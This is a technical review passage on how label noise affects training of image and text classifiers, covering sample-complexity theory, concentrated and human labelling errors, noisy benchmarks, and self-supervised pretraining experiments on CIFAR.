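Rolnick and colleagues attribute the tolerance to what happens within a batch. In a batch of 128 at α = 10, about 12 examples have labels that are certain to be correct and 116 have random ones. The random labels push the network towards every class about equally often, so their effects mostly cancel, while the 12 correct labels all push towards the true classes. The batch therefore acts like a much smaller clean one, which is why they say label noise reduces the "effective batch size".

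The cancellation is never complete. As a batch grows, the push from the correct labels grows in proportion to its size, while the leftover from the random labels grows only with its square root. Larger batches should therefore make training more robust to noise, and they did when Rolnick and colleagues trained a two-layer convolutional network on MNIST with batch sizes from 32 to 256. On CIFAR-10, the best learning rate, which sets the size of each update, fell as noise rose. This also fits the account, because smaller updates average the errors over more batches.

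They then simulated an infinitely large batch by removing the random labels and adding their average effect to the loss:

−log p_true − (α/K) Σ_k log p_k.

The second term is smallest when the network gives every class the same probability, so it makes the network less confident without favouring any wrong class. With this loss, accuracy on MNIST did not fall as α increased.

The simulation is more favourable than any real dataset because it averages over unlimited random labels as well as an unlimited batch. In a finite training set, some label errors don't cancel even across the whole set, and a network that passes over them many times can memorise them. A larger batch cannot cancel these errors. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026) derives, under several assumptions, that the effect of a fixed level of label noise need not become negligible even as the dataset grows.

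### How the required sample grows with noise

The basic calculation long predates deep learning. In *Learning From Noisy Examples*, Angluin and Laird (1988) imagined a customs official learning to recognise smugglers from luggage inspections, each of which gives the wrong result with probability η, which must be below one half. The official has a list of N possible rules, one of which is correct, and picks the one that disagrees with the fewest inspection results.

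Suppose a rule misjudges a share d of travellers. It disagrees with the inspection if the rule is wrong and the inspection right, with probability d(1 − η), or if the rule is right and the inspection wrong, with probability (1 − d)η. The total is

η + d(1 − 2η).

The correct rule has d = 0 and disagrees with the noisy results at a rate of η. A rule with error ε disagrees more often by ε(1 − 2η), whereas with clean results the gap would be ε. The uncertainty in a measured rate is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of inspections, so the official needs 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many inspections to detect a gap that is (1 − 2η) times as large.

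Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, gives the full formula. If δ is the acceptable risk of ending up with a bad rule, this many examples are enough:

m = 2 ln(2N/δ) / [ε²(1 − 2η)²].

Angluin and Laird's official wants to be 98% sure of getting a rule that is right about at least 80% of travellers. With 1,000 candidate rules, the formula gives 576 inspections when errors are very rare, 1,599 at a noise rate of 20% and 14,391 at 40%. These numbers are enough, but fewer may do. Laird found a tighter bound that grows with 1/ε instead of 1/ε². As the noise rate nears one half, *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* derives the same growth for many infinite families of rules.

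A majority vote gives a more concrete picture. Suppose several images are so alike that a classifier has to treat them as one kind, and it gives them all their most common label. With two classes, five labels and a noise rate of 40%, the vote goes wrong if three, four or five labels are wrong. The probability is

10 × 0.4³ × 0.6² + 5 × 0.4⁴ × 0.6 + 0.4⁵ = 0.32.

With 101 labels it is about 2%. The table gives both calculations for two classes and independent errors.

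| Noise rate | Signal left, 1 − 2η | Examples needed, relative to clean labels | Wrong majority among 5 labels | Wrong majority among 101 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.6 times | 1% | under 0.1% |
| 20% | 0.6 | 2.8 times | 6% | under 0.1% |
| 30% | 0.4 | 6.3 times | 16% | under 0.1% |
| 40% | 0.2 | 25 times | 32% | 2% |
| 45% | 0.1 | 100 times | 41% | 16% |

The rule also roughly predicts the MNIST thresholds. In Rolnick and colleagues' design, the true class leads each wrong class by 1/(1 + α) of the labels. If the square rule carries over to ten classes, the total number of examples needed should grow roughly as (1 + α)², and the number of correct labels among them roughly as 1 + α. Going from α = 10 to α = 50 should then require 4.6 times as many correct labels. Rolnick and colleagues measured a fivefold increase, and across all their noise levels the growth was slightly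 faster than linear.

The theorem is a limited guide to neural networks. It assumes that the learner chooses from a list of rules that is small relative to the amount of data and picks the one that disagrees with the fewest labels, whereas a large network can fit every wrong label. It also assumes that the chance of a wrong label doesn't depend on the example. Angluin and Laird give a case with an average noise rate of 49% in which a wrong rule disagrees with the labels less often than the correct one, so more data would make the learner more likely to pick the wrong rule.

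### Why small datasets lose more

A small dataset has few examples of each kind of image, so a wrong label is more likely to be the most common one by chance. A small dataset is also on a steeper part of the learning curve, the graph of accuracy against the number of examples, so losing examples lowers its accuracy more. If noise makes every dataset worth about a third of its size, a very large dataset may lose almost no accuracy, because the last two thirds of its examples were adding little.

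Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, fine-tuned a pretrained text model that reads a message and picks one of several options, such as the department that should handle it. They used up to 2,818 training examples written and labelled by a language model. With 20% symmetric noise, accuracy fell by 3.4 points on the full set and by 5.6 points on half of it.

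They also estimated how many clean examples would have given the same accuracy as each noisy set. The estimate was about 1,098 for the full set, or 39% of its size, and about 481 for the half set, or 34%. These percentages are similar, so most of the smaller set's extra loss in accuracy came from the learning curve being steeper at that size.

| Training set | Accuracy with clean labels | Accuracy with 20% wrong | Equivalent number of clean examples |
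|---|---|---|---|
| 1,413 examples, symmetric noise | 85.4% | 79.7% | 481 |
| 2,818 examples, symmetric noise | 86.9% | 83.5% | 1,098 |
| 2,818 examples, errors all going to one easily confused option | 86.9% | 79.4% | 455 |

To reach 82% accuracy, the model needed about 859 clean examples or 2,149 with 20% symmetric noise, a ratio of 2.5, compared with the 2.8 predicted by the two-class rule. The agreement is partly luck, because most of the questions had three or more options, which should make symmetric noise less harmful. Each noisy result also comes from a single training run, and Khan and Misri trust their exchange rates only to the order of magnitude. At 10% noise, they detected no loss but could not rule out a loss of up to 1.7 points.

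A simple classifier with no pretraining, based on short sequences of words and letters, lost 6.9 points on the same full set with 20% symmetric noise, twice as many as the pretrained model. The two models differ in many other ways, so pretraining may not explain the gap, but small datasets, which are common in medicine, are a natural place to test whether it helps.

Noise in the inputs can do less damage than noise in the labels. Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, trained language models on text with half the words or word fragments corrupted in some of the samples. According to their fitted curves, a dataset with half its samples corrupted was worth a clean dataset about half its size for predicting the next word, and about 60% of its size for translation. The corrupted samples therefore took away little, if anything, from the value of the clean ones. In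 contrast, when there are two classes, a training set with half its labels wrong is worth no clean labels.

### More labels or cleaner labels

If noisy labels are cheap enough, collecting more of them can be better than cleaning a smaller set. Under the square rule, with two classes and random errors, a noisy label is worth (1 − 2η)² of a clean one, where η is the noise rate. At a noise rate of 20%, a noisy label is therefore worth buying if it costs less than 36% as much as a clean one. At 40%, the limit is 4%.

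*Image recognition from raw labels collected without annotators* (Yilmaz and Heckel, 2020) tested on CIFAR-10 whether more noisy labels can make up for fewer clean ones. The dataset's creators had gathered candidate images by keyword search, then paid people to remove the wrong ones. Yilmaz and Heckel went back to the unchecked search results, about half of which had wrong labels. They replaced a growing share of the clean training images with 1, 3 or 10 times as many unchecked ones. For example, replacing half the clean set at a ratio of three leaves 25,000 clean images and adds 75,000 unchecked ones.

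When each clean image removed was replaced with one unchecked image, accuracy fell as the share of replaced images grew. When each was replaced with ten, about five of which were correctly labelled, accuracy rose despite the increasing noise rate. An 18-layer network reached 92.2% accuracy when trained on the full unchecked set of 426,500 images, compared with 85.2% when trained on the 50,000 clean images.

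They repeated the comparison on 100 ImageNet classes, using 1.45 million images found by searching user tags on the photo site Flickr. Only 10% to 50% of the labels were correct, depending on the class, but training on these images gave an error rate of 10.6%, compared with 15% for training on 130,000 clean images. Even at 10%, the noisy set would have had about 145,000 correct labels, more than the clean set. Both results depend on early stopping, and the CIFAR-10 scores are peak accuracies.

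The best mix of correct and noisy labels also depends on the budget. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, fine-tuned a language model with 8 billion weights on yes-or-no questions about text. Correct labels cost one unit each, and labels from a much smaller model cost a tenth of a unit. They trained the larger model on the cheaper labels first, then on the correct ones.

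| Budget, in units | Best share of cheap labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 65 | 100% | 70% |
| 257 | 90% | 77% |
| 1,025 | 30% | 82% |
| 4,097 | 0% | 87% |

On a small budget, 650 cheap, noisy labels were more useful than 65 correct ones, but on a large budget the noisy labels were a waste of money. The square rule alone would not predict this switch, because it gives a noisy label the same value relative to a correct one at any budget. One likely reason is that a small model tends to make the same mistakes on similar questions, and these do not cancel out however many labels one buys.

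### Which wrong labels do the most harm

Rolnick and colleagues also tested errors that favour some classes over others. They used MNIST with α = 20, where about 14% of the labels are correct and each wrong class gets 9.5% under uniform noise. They then made one wrong class steadily more common, until it was as frequent as the true class. Accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise until the two were almost equally frequent, as the flipping threshold predicts for a large dataset. Favouring a class that networks easily confuse with the true one made little difference compared with favouring a random class. If anything, the random class did slightly more harm.

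In Khan and Misri's experiment, by contrast, sending all the errors to one easily confused option more than doubled the loss, even though the correct label still outnumbered the wrong one 80% to 20%. Their training set was far smaller, and a small set gives a network less evidence to tell a true majority from chance. They did not test sending all the errors to a random option, so they could not separate the effect of concentrating the errors from the effect of the options being similar.

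Search results also contain images that belong to none of the classes. The search term "Tomcat", used to find cats, mostly returned a fighter jet, a species of insect and web server software. Rolnick and colleagues imitated this error by adding images from CIFAR-100, a dataset with different classes, and giving them random CIFAR-10 labels. Accuracy fell only about half as much as when the mislabelled images came from CIFAR-10 itself. Images of random pixels did not lower accuracy at all. A jet labelled "cat" teaches the network something false about jets, but this may hardly affect its accuracy on a test set of cats, dogs and trucks.

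Wei, Tao and colleagues (2021) found in *Open-set Label Noise Can Improve Robustness Against Inherent Label Noise* that randomly labeled images from outside the training classes can help. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 together with up to 300,000 of these images. When the CIFAR-10 labels were clean, a small outside set lowered accuracy, but the harm faded as the set grew. When 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels were wrong, a large outside set raised accuracy above that of ordinary training. Randomly labeled extra images from the CIFAR-10 classes lowered accuracy in both cases.

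Wei and colleagues suggest that the outside images take up capacity that the network would otherwise use to memorise the wrong CIFAR-10 labels. As evidence, they found that the network fitted those wrong labels more slowly as the outside set grew.

Unrelated images may also explain why real search errors did less damage than artificial ones in Yilmaz and Heckel's work. They compared training on 50,000 unchecked images with training on CIFAR-10 after randomly changing 45% of its labels, which gave both sets a similar noise rate. Training too long on the unchecked images lowered accuracy much less. Search errors did more harm when Yilmaz and Heckel added 35 more ImageNet classes, some with overlapping search terms. The network then often classified ice lollies as ice cream, and its overall accuracy was lower than after training on clean images of the same 135 classes.

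## Errors concentrated in particular classes, sources or images

A noise rate is an average over the whole training set, but errors are rarely spread evenly in real datasets. Some classes are harder than others, some annotators are less careful, and labels often come from several sources. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) splits labelling errors into parts due to the item, the annotator and the annotator's working context. When errors are concentrated in one part of the data, a wrong label can become the most common one there, even if the overall noise rate is far below the flipping threshold.

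### A training set with two sources

Suppose a collection of cat and dog photographs comes from two sources. Source A supplies 70% of the images and mislabels 5% of them. Source B supplies the other 30% and mislabels 60% of them. The overall noise rate is 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 21.5%.

Of every 1,000 cats, 785 are labelled "cat" and 215 are labelled "dog". A model that cannot distinguish the sources does best by predicting "cat" for all of them, and with enough data it makes no mistakes. But images from different sources often differ in resolution, lighting or framing. Of the 300 cats from source B, 180 are labelled "dog", so a model that can distinguish the sources lowers its training loss by predicting "dog" for all 300. On clean test images in the same proportions, its accuracy is 70%, because it misclassifies every image from source B.

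The model doesn't have to recognise the source perfectly. If an image's appearance makes it likely with probability b that it came from B, the chance that its label is wrong is 0.05 + 0.55b, which exceeds one half once b is above about 0.82. If there were ten classes and B's errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong ones, the same 60% error rate would do far less harm, because 40% of B's cat images would still be labelled "cat" and each wrong label would be applied to only about 6.7%.

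Collecting more data from both sources only gives the model more evidence for the wrong rule. Even a model that ignores the source would do better if trained on A alone. By the square rule for two classes, 10,000 labels from the mixture are about as useful as 3,250 clean ones, while the 7,000 from A are about as useful as 5,670.

Source B's labels are still somewhat useful if we know how it errs. Perantoni and Bruzzone (2025), in *A Novel Technique for Robust Training of Deep Networks*, work with satellite images, for which outdated digital maps provide many cheap but unreliable labels. They give each source its own transition matrix, which they estimate by training a classifier on a small reliable dataset and comparing its predictions with the source's labels. During training, the matrix converts the network's predictions into the labels the source would be expected to give, and the loss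 compares these with the labels it actually gave. In the example, a "dog" label from source B would count as weak evidence for "cat". The method requires a record of where each label came from, which many merged datasets lack.

### When more data stops helping

In *Label Noise Types and Their Effects on Deep Learning*, Algan and Ulusoy tested whether a larger training set makes up for wrong labels. They trained networks on 1% to 100% of Fashion-MNIST with 35% of the labels wrong, and compared symmetric, class-dependent, locally concentrated and instance-dependent noise. The locally concentrated noise changed the labels of whole clusters of similar images, while their instance-dependent noise put the errors near the class boundaries.

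| Kind of noise | 1% of training images | 10% | 40% | 70% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | 70% | 82% | 88% | 89% | 89% |
| Class-dependent | 62% | 76% | 86% | 87% | 89% |
| Locally concentrated | 65% | 74% | 81% | 83% | 83% |
| Near class boundaries | 66% | 77% | 75% | 75% | 76% |

With the first three kinds of noise, accuracy on clean test images kept rising well after the network had 10% of the data. With errors near the boundaries, accuracy stopped rising once the network had that much data, 13 points below the final result for symmetric noise.

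The network's scores on noisy labels suggest why. After training on the full set with boundary noise, it matched 83% of the labels on held-out images with the same kind of noise. Only 65% of the held-out labels were correct, so it must have predicted many of the wrong ones. It could not have memorised them, because it was not trained on those images. It had learned a general rule that put the boundary in the wrong place, and more examples of the same errors reinforced that rule.

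Dropout, which slows memorisation, therefore helped little when the errors lay near the boundaries. On CIFAR-100, at noise rates from 25% to 55%, it improved test accuracy by only 2% to 6% under this noise, compared with 18% to 80% under symmetric noise.

Errors near a boundary are not always worse than random ones. In *Hard Cases, Bad Labels*, Uy (2026) made mistakes more likely on examples that were hard to classify, but kept the probability of a wrong label below 45% for every example. The experiment used three small tabular datasets and logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, which was trained on up to 120 labels, with examples selected where its predictions were least certain. Uy compared these errors with random ones, matching the average share of wrong labels that the classifier received. Concentrating the errors did no reliable extra harm on any dataset. On one, a set of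 telescope readings, it did 1.4 to 1.9 points less harm at noise rates of 10% and 15%. Uy does not explain the reduction, but the general result fits the two-source example, since the correct label remained more likely than a wrong one in every case.

### How people mislabel CIFAR-10

Researchers can give artificial noise any pattern, so its relevance depends on how people actually make mistakes. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) introduced CIFAR-N, which adds human labels from Amazon's Mechanical Turk to the training images of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. For the CIFAR-10 part, CIFAR-10N, 747 workers together supplied three labels for each of the 50,000 images.

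CIFAR-10N provides five sets of labels, built from three workers' labels for each image. Three "random" sets use one of the three labels for each image, and 17% to 18% of their labels are wrong. The "aggregate" set uses the majority vote, and about 9% of its labels are wrong. The "worst" set uses a wrong label wherever any of the three workers gave one, so its error rate is about 40%. Researchers can therefore study human errors at several noise rates on the same images.

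These errors depend on the image as well as its class. Some kinds of cat, for example, might be mistaken for dogs more often than others. The CIFAR-N team divided each class into clusters of similar images and found that the mix of wrong labels differed between clusters. They also made synthetic labels with the same transition matrix as the human ones, so both sets had the same noise rate and the same confusions between classes. Networks trained on the human labels were up to 6% less accurate than those trained on the synthetic labels. The gap did not appear with every training method, and with early-learning regularisation the networks trained on human labels were more accurate.

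### Groups of similar mistakes

Lim, Larson and Leach (2024), in *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise*, looked for the cause of this gap in one of the random sets. They trained 1,500 networks, each time leaving out 30% of the labels they were studying, and compared how often networks predicted a given label with and without training on it. A label that networks predict only after training on it has been memorised. If networks predict a wrong label for an image that was left out, they must have learned the mistake from other images.

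Human errors fell into this second group more often than synthetic errors did. Networks never learned many of the synthetic errors, even when they trained on them.

The team then took the wrong human labels that networks predicted more than 60% of the time in both conditions, and plotted the images using features from CLIP, a model trained on 400 million image-caption pairs. The images formed tight groups inside their true classes, and the wrong label was usually the nearest other class. One group of deer was labelled "horse", for example, and a group of airplanes "ship" or "bird". Some of the deer look more like moose, so a few of these cases may be unusual images rather than plain mistakes. The evidence for the groups is a two-dimensional plot, which can distort distances.

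A network can learn errors as if they were a true pattern when the errors fall on similar images. If thirty similar deer are labelled "horse", nothing in the training data distinguishes them from thirty horses of an unusual kind. Random errors mostly cancel, but errors on similar images all push the weights in the same direction, as correct labels do. Early stopping should therefore help less, because the network can learn these errors at the same time as the true pattern rather than later.

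To test concentrated label errors, Lim and colleagues picked random points in CLIP feature space and gave every image within a certain distance of each point the label of the nearest other class. They compared these grouped errors with errors near the class boundaries at the same noise rates.

| Dataset and noise rate | Accuracy, errors near boundaries | Accuracy, errors in groups |
|---|---|---|
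| CIFAR-10, 35% | 84.4% | 75.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 70% | 46.6% | 27.2% |
| CIFAR-100, 35% | 63.4% | 46.2% |
| CIFAR-100, 70% | 47.1% | 17.5% |

These results are for ordinary training, but all five noise-handling methods in the comparison also did worse on grouped errors. The artificial groups are probably harsher than groups of human errors, because every image within the chosen distance gets a wrong label.

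Grouped errors also defeat a common way of finding mistakes, which is to keep only examples whose labels agree with those of similar images. Shubham, Karjol and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Data Symmetries to Select an Optimal Subset of Training Data*, give a formula for what such a filter leaves behind. If a share α of the labels is wrong and the majority label among an image's neighbours is right with probability λ, in both of two classes, the share of wrong labels that remains is

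α(1 − λ) / [α(1 − λ) + (1 − α)λ].

If 20% of the labels are wrong and the majority label among an example's neighbours is right 90% of the time, discarding labels that disagree with that majority lowers the noise rate to about 3%. In a group where 60% of the labels are wrong and the majority is right only 10% of the time, the same filter raises the noise rate to 93%, because it discards most of the correct labels.

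### Rare classes, small groups and separate sites

Small parts of a dataset hardly affect the overall noise rate. A group that makes up 5% of the training set and has 60% of its labels wrong adds only three percentage points.

Mislabelled images from a common class can also make up a large share of a rare one. Suppose 500 images belong to a common class and 50 to a rare one. If annotators label all the rare images correctly but give 5% of the common ones the rare label, those 25 errors make up a third of the 75 images labelled as the rare class.

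Correcting labels without regard to class size may therefore achieve little. In *CARE*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2026) used a version of CIFAR-100 in which the most common class had ten times as many images as the rarest and half the labels were wrong. They corrected the labels in three ways, twice using an existing method with different settings and once using their own, and fine-tuned CLIP on each result. Their method requires stronger agreement between several sources of evidence before accepting a label in a rare class.

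| Training labels | Share wrong | Common classes | Rare classes | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 0% | 86.2% | 82.9% | 84.8% |
| Noisy labels | 50% | 79.6% | 78.8% | 79.5% |
| Existing method, first setting | 24% | 80.6% | 78.2% | 79.6% |
| Existing method, second setting | 25% | 77.0% | 77.0% | 76.8% |
| Stricter with rare classes | 28% | 81.4% | 80.2% | 80.9% |

Halving the noise rate barely improved the result with one setting and lowered it by 2.7 points with the other. The labels with the highest remaining noise rate of the three gave the best result. Li and colleagues attribute this to the adjustment for class size used when training on uneven classes. The adjustment depends on the number of labels in each class, so mistakes in the rare classes make it too large or too small. The best correction gained only 1.4 points over the uncorrected labels, but the overall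 noise rate was still a poor guide to which labels to train on.

A minority within a class can suffer in the same way. In Waterbirds, a standard benchmark, most waterbirds appear against water, and networks tend to rely on the background. Researchers therefore measure accuracy on the worst group, such as waterbirds on land. Many remedies give more weight to examples with a high loss because these often belong to the minority group, but mislabelled examples have a high loss too. In *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that worst-group accuracy could fall substantially when errors were concentrated in minority groups, even at a moderate overall noise rate and even with a method that uses an image's neighbours to correct its label. Their own method performed better, but it needs a small set of examples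 with clean labels and known groups.

Data from several hospitals can combine all these problems. In federated learning, each site trains on its own data and shares only its model or updates to it, so nobody can inspect the pooled labels. *FB-NLL* (2026) simulates some sites with perfect labels and others with noise rates between a chosen minimum and 100%. *One Round Is All You Need* (2026) considers hospitals that each record only some diseases. If a hospital never records a disease, every patient in its data is labelled as not having it. If 5% of its patients have the disease, only 5% of its labels for that disease are wrong, but those errors cover every patient who has it.

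The FedNoRo method looks for noisy sites by their unusual losses and gives them less weight. Its detection step doesn't help when every hospital leaves some disease out of its labels, because every site then has noisy labels for at least one disease.

### Cleaning labels in order of priority

Medical experts rarely have time to check a whole dataset. Bernhardt, Castro and colleagues (2022), in *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints*, studied which labels they should check first. A classifier trained on the noisy data gives each image a score,

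score = CE(label, p) − H(p).

The first term is the cross-entropy between the current label and the classifier's predictions p, which is large when they disagree. The second is the entropy of the predictions, which measures how unsure the classifier is. Subtracting it lowers the rank of ambiguous images, which may need several expert opinions to settle.

The team tested the approach on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 images with about 51 human labels each, and on 26,684 chest X-rays. Software had extracted the X-rays' original labels from medical reports. Radiologists later labelled the images again, and the team treated their labels as correct. The noise rate was 12.6% overall but varied greatly with the original label. Radiologists found no pneumonia-like opacity in 55% of the 808 images that the software had labelled "pneumonia", and they found such an opacity in 8% of those labelled "no finding".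 About half of the images had unclear original labels, and the team itself set the noise rate for these at 10%.

Checking images in order of priority brought the X-ray labels to 90% correct with a third as many new annotations as checking them in random order. For this task the team left out the entropy term, which had made little difference.

Wrong labels did less damage to a network with self-supervised pretraining than to one trained from scratch on 5,000 CIFAR-10H images. When 30% of the labels were wrong, accuracy fell from 73.6% to 64.1% for the network trained from scratch, but only from 80.7% to 78.7% for the pretrained one. The errors came from real disagreements between annotators, exaggerated to reach 30%, so pretraining can help with noise that is concentrated in ambiguous images.

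The advantage disappeared under another noise pattern. Bernhardt and colleagues compared a pretrained network with co-teaching, a noise-handling method in which two networks each select low-loss examples for the other. They used 10,000 training images with a noise rate of 40%, and the test labels had the same kind of noise.

| Noise pattern and model | Clean test labels | Noisy test labels | After relabelling 10% of test images | After relabelling 20% |
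|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric, co-teaching | 73.3% | 45.2% | 54.4% | 62.5% |
| Symmetric, pretrained | 80.2% | 48.9% | 58.5% | 67.4% |
| Instance-dependent, co-teaching | 69.9% | 45.9% | 50.0% | 55.9% |
| Instance-dependent, pretrained | 65.8% | 46.5% | 49.9% | 55.3% |

The pretrained network lost 14 points and co-teaching only three when the pattern of errors changed but the rate stayed at 40%. The team had deliberately given the pretrained network weaker safeguards against overfitting, so the comparison is not a fair test of pretraining. The result still supports their conclusion that the pattern of errors can matter as much as the average rate. The pattern also affected cleaning. Among the first 10% of test images that the method selected, 97.5% were mislabelled under symmetric noise and 86.8% under instance-dependent noise.

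### Noisy test labels and model comparisons

The same experiment shows that wrong test labels can make the worse model score higher. Under instance-dependent noise, co-teaching scored four points higher than the pretrained network on clean test labels but slightly lower on noisy ones. Relabelling 10% of the test images put co-teaching ahead by less than a tenth of a point, which is within the variation between runs. Relabelling 20% widened its lead to 0.6 points.

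Under symmetric noise, the straight-line formula given earlier predicts noisy scores of 45.2% and 49.0% for the two networks in the table, almost exactly what the team measured. For instance-dependent noise, it predicts 43.3% for co-teaching and 41.0% for the pretrained network, but their actual scores were 2.6 and 5.5 points higher. The pretrained network apparently gained more because its mistakes more often matched the errors in the test labels.

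*Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) proves that symmetric noise with the same rate for every input is the only kind that guarantees a correct choice of model by accuracy on noisy labels, for every dataset and set of models. In one of its examples, 42% of labels were wrong, and all the mislabeled examples from a given class had the same wrong label. Choosing the depth of a decision tree by its accuracy on the noisy labels gave a tree that was 18% less accurate on clean labels than the best one.

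Northcutt and colleagues compared 34 ImageNet models and found that correcting the test labels left the overall ranking largely unchanged. On the mislabelled images alone, the correction nearly reversed the ranking. NASNet, a large network, fell from first to 29th, while the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. They suggest that larger networks reproduce systematic label errors more closely, or that years of choosing designs by their score on the original labels have favoured designs that reproduce those errors. The effect on the overall ranking grows with the noise rate. They estimate that ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels if mislabelled images made up 9% of the test set instead of 2.9%.

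More recent corrections have also changed scores more than rankings. On a sample of ImageNet-Hard, a collection of images that models often get wrong, Guo found a correlation of 0.90 between the rankings before and after correction, where 1 means identical rankings. But a model's score can stay about the same even when many of its answers are marked differently. One model's accuracy on a set of relabelled images rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%, although the new labels turned 26% of its errors into correct answers and 13% of its correct answers into errors.

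Correcting labels can also reverse a conclusion about a whole group of models. Guo took 22 models that classify images by matching them with text and compared their accuracy on ImageNet-Hard with what their ordinary accuracy would predict. They scored 3.7 points below the prediction with the original labels, but 2.1 points above it with corrected labels for the whole benchmark.

Outside image classification, correcting labels has sometimes changed model rankings much more. *RePOPE* (2025) relabelled a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about whether an object appears in an image. The errors were spread unevenly between the "yes" and "no" answers, and some models dropped to the bottom of the ranking once the labels were corrected. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) corrected part of a benchmark in which AI systems turn questions into database queries,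 and found only a weak correlation between the rankings before and after correction.

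## Direct comparison of training from scratch with label-free pretraining on the same images

In November 2025, Szczecina and colleagues first posted their comparison of training from scratch with in-domain pretraining, using CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They have since added experiments on satellite images, a million clothing photographs and image segmentation.

### The two-stage procedure

Szczecina and colleagues started with two identical copies of ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, with random weights. They trained one on the noisy labels for 10 epochs. They pretrained the other on the same 50,000 images with SimCLR for 100 epochs, then trained it on the same noisy labels for 10 epochs. In both cases, supervised training updated all the weights and used no noise-handling method. They ran each comparison with five random seeds, measured accuracy on clean test labels, and repeated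 the main experiment with Barlow Twins in place of SimCLR.

Symmetric noise was added by replacing a chosen share of the labels with a different class, so the reported noise rate is the true share of wrong labels. Supervised training lasted 10 epochs because networks began to overfit at about that point on the clean versions of both datasets.

### Accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

| Noise rate, CIFAR-10 | From scratch | After SimCLR | Gain, in points | Gain beyond the head start on clean labels | 1 − η |
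|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83.27% | 88.63% | 5.4 | 0 | 100% |
| 20% | 80.42% | 86.46% | 6.0 | 0.7 | 80% |
| 40% | 73.00% | 82.76% | 9.8 | 4.4 | 60% |
| 60% | 59.50% | 77.50% | 18.0 | 12.6 | 40% |
| 80% | 27.28% | 57.16% | 29.9 | 24.5 | 20% |

SimCLR pretraining raised accuracy by 5.4 points even with clean labels, a gain unrelated to noise robustness. Going from clean labels to 80% noise lowered accuracy by 56.0 points for the network trained from scratch and by 31.5 for the pretrained one, so most of the gap between them at 80% noise comes from the pretrained network's greater robustness. At 20% noise, the gap is only 0.7 points larger than with clean labels, which is less than the usual variation between runs.

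At a noise rate η of 20%, the network trained from scratch scored almost exactly 1 − η, the accuracy of a model that copies the label noise. The match is a coincidence, because this network was right only 83% of the time with clean labels. If it had made its usual mistakes and also copied all the label noise, it would have scored about 67% at a noise rate of 20%, 51% at 40%, 34% at 60% and 18% at 80%. Its real scores were well above these until the noise reached 80%. The network had little time to memorise in ten epochs, so most of the accuracy it lost at moderate noise rates probably came from having fewer correct labels and learning poorer features, which pretraining can improve.

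On CIFAR-100, Barlow Twins did better than SimCLR at every noise rate, whereas on CIFAR-10 it did slightly worse.

| Noise rate, CIFAR-100 | From scratch | After SimCLR | After Barlow Twins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 56.21% | 59.41% | 62.76% |
| 20% | 50.03% | 55.17% | 58.07% |
| 40% | 41.40% | 50.43% | 53.05% |
| 60% | 27.42% | 41.79% | 45.31% |
| 80% | 9.74% | 22.95% | 30.89% |

The network trained from scratch lost 46.5 points between clean labels and 80% noise, while the SimCLR network lost 36.5 and the Barlow Twins network lost 31.9. SimCLR's lead over the network trained from scratch fell from 14.4 points at 60% noise to 13.2 at 80%, so the advantage of pretraining did not always grow with the noise.

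Pretraining with SimCLR for just ten epochs produced a large part of the improvement, and the gains began to level off after about 50 epochs.

### Features before and after training on noisy labels

Szczecina and colleagues plotted CIFAR-10 images with UMAP, which reduces a network's features to two dimensions. Before any supervised training, images of the same class already formed clusters in the plot of the SimCLR network's features. The plot for a network with random weights showed no such clusters.

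They then measured how well the classes separated after supervised training, using the silhouette score, which compares an image's distance to others in its own class with its distance to the nearest other class. A score of 1 means compact, well-separated classes, and a score near 0 means overlapping classes. As the noise rate rose from 0% to 60%, the score fell from 0.21 to 0.08 for the network trained from scratch, but only from 0.33 to 0.27 for the pretrained one.

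This fits the idea that pretraining protects features from wrong labels, but the measure is rough. The scores come from the two-dimensional maps, which can distort distances. Both networks also scored higher at 20% noise than with clean labels, although their accuracy fell. A network trained from scratch might have poor features at 60% noise only because it saw too few correct labels in ten epochs.

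### Smaller gains with human errors

Szczecina and colleagues also trained on the human labels of CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, where pretraining helped less.

| Training labels | Noise rate | From scratch | After SimCLR | Gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N, majority vote | 9% | 81.14% | 85.54% | 4.4 |
| CIFAR-10N, worst of three labels | 40% | 72.73% | 78.71% | 6.0 |
| CIFAR-10, symmetric noise | 40% | 73.00% | 82.76% | 9.8 |
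| CIFAR-100N | 40% | 43.91% | 47.60% | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric noise | 40% | 41.40% | 50.43% | 9.0 |

These gains are about the same size as the gains from pretraining with clean labels, which were 5.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.2 on CIFAR-100. SimCLR therefore made the network more accurate in general, but hardly more robust to human mistakes. When human error made 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels wrong, accuracy fell 10.5 points from the clean-label result for the network trained from scratch and 9.9 points for the pretrained one.

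Pretraining in these runs lasted 50 epochs instead of 100. This probably explains little of the difference, because the gains under symmetric noise had nearly levelled off by 50 epochs. A more likely cause is that human labelling errors tend to occur in groups of similar images, and the encoder also gives these images similar features.

Bernhardt and colleagues found a larger benefit on CIFAR-10H, but with a tenth as many training images and a different pattern of human errors.

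### Longer supervised training

A network has little time to memorise wrong labels in ten epochs, so Szczecina and colleagues extended supervised training to 100 epochs on CIFAR-100 with 60% symmetric noise. They pretrained with SimCLR for only 25 epochs.

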